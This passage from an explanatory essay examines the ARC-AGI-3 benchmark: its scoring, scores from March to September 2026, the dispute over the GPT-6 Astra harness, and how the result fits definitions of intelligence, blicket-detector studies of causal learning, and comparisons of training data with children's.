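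Later levels count for more. In the foundation's example of a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. One that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. An AI can therefore score higher by learning part of a game efficiently than by finishing it slowly.

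An AI can also earn extra credit by using fewer actions than people, up to a limit. The foundation's paper and *VISTA* (2026), a study of how models play the public games, both give this limit as 115 per cent for a level, but the formula in the foundation's paper squares 1.15, which gives 132 per cent. The difference has little effect, because a game's total score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

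The action count includes both the actions used to explore a game and those used to carry out a solution. Suppose a level takes 30 actions for someone who already knows the rules, 50 for a person playing it for the first time, and 40 for an AI. The person took 20 extra actions and the AI took 10, so the AI may have needed half as much exploration, although its total is only a fifth lower. The foundation records the smallest number of actions for a player who knows the game, but does not subtract it when calculating the score. Subtracting it would make the score a better measure of efficiency in learning causes.

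### The scores from March to September 2026

The foundation's launch announcement gave frontier AI a score of 0.26 per cent. The April 2026 revision of its paper gives 0.50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release. Slowness alone does not explain these scores. ARC Prize stops an AI after five times the human number of actions on a level, so an AI that completed every level just inside that limit would score 4 per cent. An AI that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7 per cent.

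| Date | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Scores rose unevenly. Two models that ARC Prize tested in the months after the launch did no better than Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

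In April, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in these scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. The scores improved rapidly within the next five months.

### What the harness keeps between moves

A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. All the scores above come from harnesses that treat every company's models alike. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports results from a second harness, on which Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

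The Standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes and discards its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaces the oldest parts of a long record with a summary, a step called compaction.

ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses before it answers.

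| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. On the Standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

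On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, up from 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports compared that 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two figures come from different harnesses.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with preserved reasoning and compaction. The model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such settings to keep the comparison between companies fair.

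The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives them all the same memory. The Provider Adapter seems more appropriate for judging whether a system can learn as efficiently as a person. Human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and the definitions of Legg and Hutter, Chollet and Bennett all apply to a whole system, including its memory. OpenAI's features also work on any long task, unlike a harness written for particular games. The foundation found that one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

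### Astra compared with people

Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed people by this measure. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. It now thinks frontier models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they have learned a game's rules.

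The comparison with humans may overstate Astra's performance. ARC Prize paid its human players a fixed fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. This gave them a reason to finish quickly but little reason to use few actions, so it often made more sense to try a key and see what it did than to stop and think. Players paid to use fewer actions might have set a harder standard. However, the human median also excludes everyone who failed a level, which makes it harder to beat on difficult levels.

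Despite its advantage in actions, Astra cost more per game than people did. Its score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Bennett, who wants an adaptable system to use little energy as well as few examples, would count this against Astra.

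### What the result means under each definition

Under the definition based on predictive accuracy, the result is only indirect evidence, because the games reward winning rather than forecasting. But Astra seems to have used predictions. It kept short notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run programs, and for one maze game it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

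The score resembles Legg and Hutter's measure more closely, since it averages an agent's success over many environments. But it weights all the games equally instead of favouring those with short programs. People also designed every game for people to solve. A high average over 55 such games is weak evidence of how well an agent would do across all computable environments, most of which would be meaningless to a human player.

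The main difficulty for Chollet's definition is that his formula counts priors as well as experience during the test. A model that takes few actions in an unfamiliar game gets little experience there, but its priors include whatever it gained in training.

OpenAI does not publish a full account of Astra's training data, so nobody outside the company can estimate its priors. ARC Prize tries to limit them by using private games that differ in kind from the public ones. It also aims to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but it cannot inspect a company's training data to check. A model might have practised on thousands of invented games with hidden rules. Most people would call the resulting skill general, but the practice would still lower the model's score in Chollet's formula.

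The games come closest to testing efficiency in learning causes. Every action is an intervention, and a player who needs fewer actions to find out what the controls do has learned their effects more efficiently. ARC Prize says the test required AI to build causal models of unfamiliar worlds and that Astra has done so. But under the games' rules the same action always produces the same result, whereas the barometer and the drug trial involved chance and hidden causes. The score also doesn't measure knowledge of causes that are irrelevant to winning.

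ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have a narrow format and fixed goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

### Astra and other proposed tests

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests for general intelligence that researchers had proposed since Turing. It found that none of these tests was generally accepted. Astra has no result on several of them.

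The comparison cites evidence from earlier GPT models for both Turing's conversation test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Other proposed tests require abilities that a language model lacks by itself. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

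Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AGI, answered Jensen Huang's announcement by pointing to a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The test has ten very different tasks, and Marcus and Brundage would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. This breadth makes it harder to pass by specialising, but the test sets no limit on training, so it does not measure how efficiently a system learns.

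Astra's available results vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software; and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. An advocate of pluralism could take these figures as a profile of separate abilities, and someone who judges intelligence by breadth could reasonably be impressed by them.

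The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it, so the proof is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

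### Finding what activates a detector

Psychologists have a more direct test of causal learning. In 2000 Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on top. A child watches or tries some combinations and then says which blocks are blickets.

In one version, block A sets off the detector by itself, block B does not, and the two together do. Both blocks have been on the detector when it lit up, so a learner who merely associates blocks with light might call both blickets. Gopnik and colleagues reported in 2001 that three- and four-year-olds usually chose only A.

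The test becomes harder if the detector needs two blickets at once. Suppose two of four blocks are blickets. Anyone who tries the blocks one at a time will see nothing happen and may conclude that none is a blicket. A better method is to put all four on, so that the detector lights, and then take each one off in turn and put it back. The light goes out only when a blicket is missing, so five trials identify both.

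Eliza Kosoy, Gopnik and colleagues adapted the detector for machines in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022). An overhypothesis is a general belief about how causes work, such as "detectors like this need two blocks". Most of the systems could learn a particular arrangement they had met in training but, unlike young children, could not carry the general belief over to new blocks.

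In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose their own experiments in a text version of the task. The models did well when one blicket was enough to activate the detector and much worse when it needed two, even when the evidence was equally strong. Their mistakes resembled those of adults more than those of children, who more readily accept that the detector needs two blocks. The researchers suggest that the models learned this bias from text written by adults. Models did better when the researchers made them list several hypotheses and eliminate those the evidence ruled out.

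These results are for models from 2022 and 2025. A frontier model of late 2026 might well solve the same task easily, but its success would be hard to interpret. Textbooks and papers have described the blicket detector, including the two-block version, for years, so a model could recognise the experiment instead of working out the causes. A good modern version would need an unfamiliar device with an unfamiliar rule.

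*DiG-bench* (August 2026) uses text-based games whose rules a player has to discover. It compares a model's progress with and without access to the rules. The difference shows how much of the difficulty comes from discovering the rules, which an ordinary game score cannot show.

*DiG-bench* also tested how much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 came from reading pictures, using five text games that imitated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. People needed fewer steps than models in the originals, but the paper did not find this advantage in the text versions. The imitation was rough, because some of the original puzzles depend on space and shape. The result still suggests that part of the gap between people and models in early 2026 came from handling visual information rather than from learning rules. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, on the grounds that Opus 4.6 could solve some games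 from the same images once a harness gave it the right strategy.

### How much data people and models use

Children in English-speaking countries hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020. In 2025 Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is 270,000 times that 100 million. Most of the companies with the strongest models no longer publish such figures.

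Part of this gap may reflect how developers train models rather than how much text a network needs. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the best models learned from at most 100 million words and outperformed some models trained on trillions of words on tests that mostly covered grammar. Learning grammar may take far less text than learning about the world. A model that can discuss both Roman law and organic chemistry has also learned much that no 13-year-old knows, so the two amounts of data produced different abilities.

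Words are also only part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which her eyes have sent her brain about two megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At about four bytes a token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child and the model receive nearly the same amount of data if we count everything that reaches them. But most visual input is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without it. Chollet's formula would count only the information relevant to the task, which nobody knows how to measure for either learner.

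People also start with what evolution has built in. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so inherited knowledge can't exceed about 800 megabytes, which is tiny compared with Qwen3's training text. In September 2026 Astra needed about half as many actions as a typical adult to complete an ARC-AGI-3 level, but it had probably read more text than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes.
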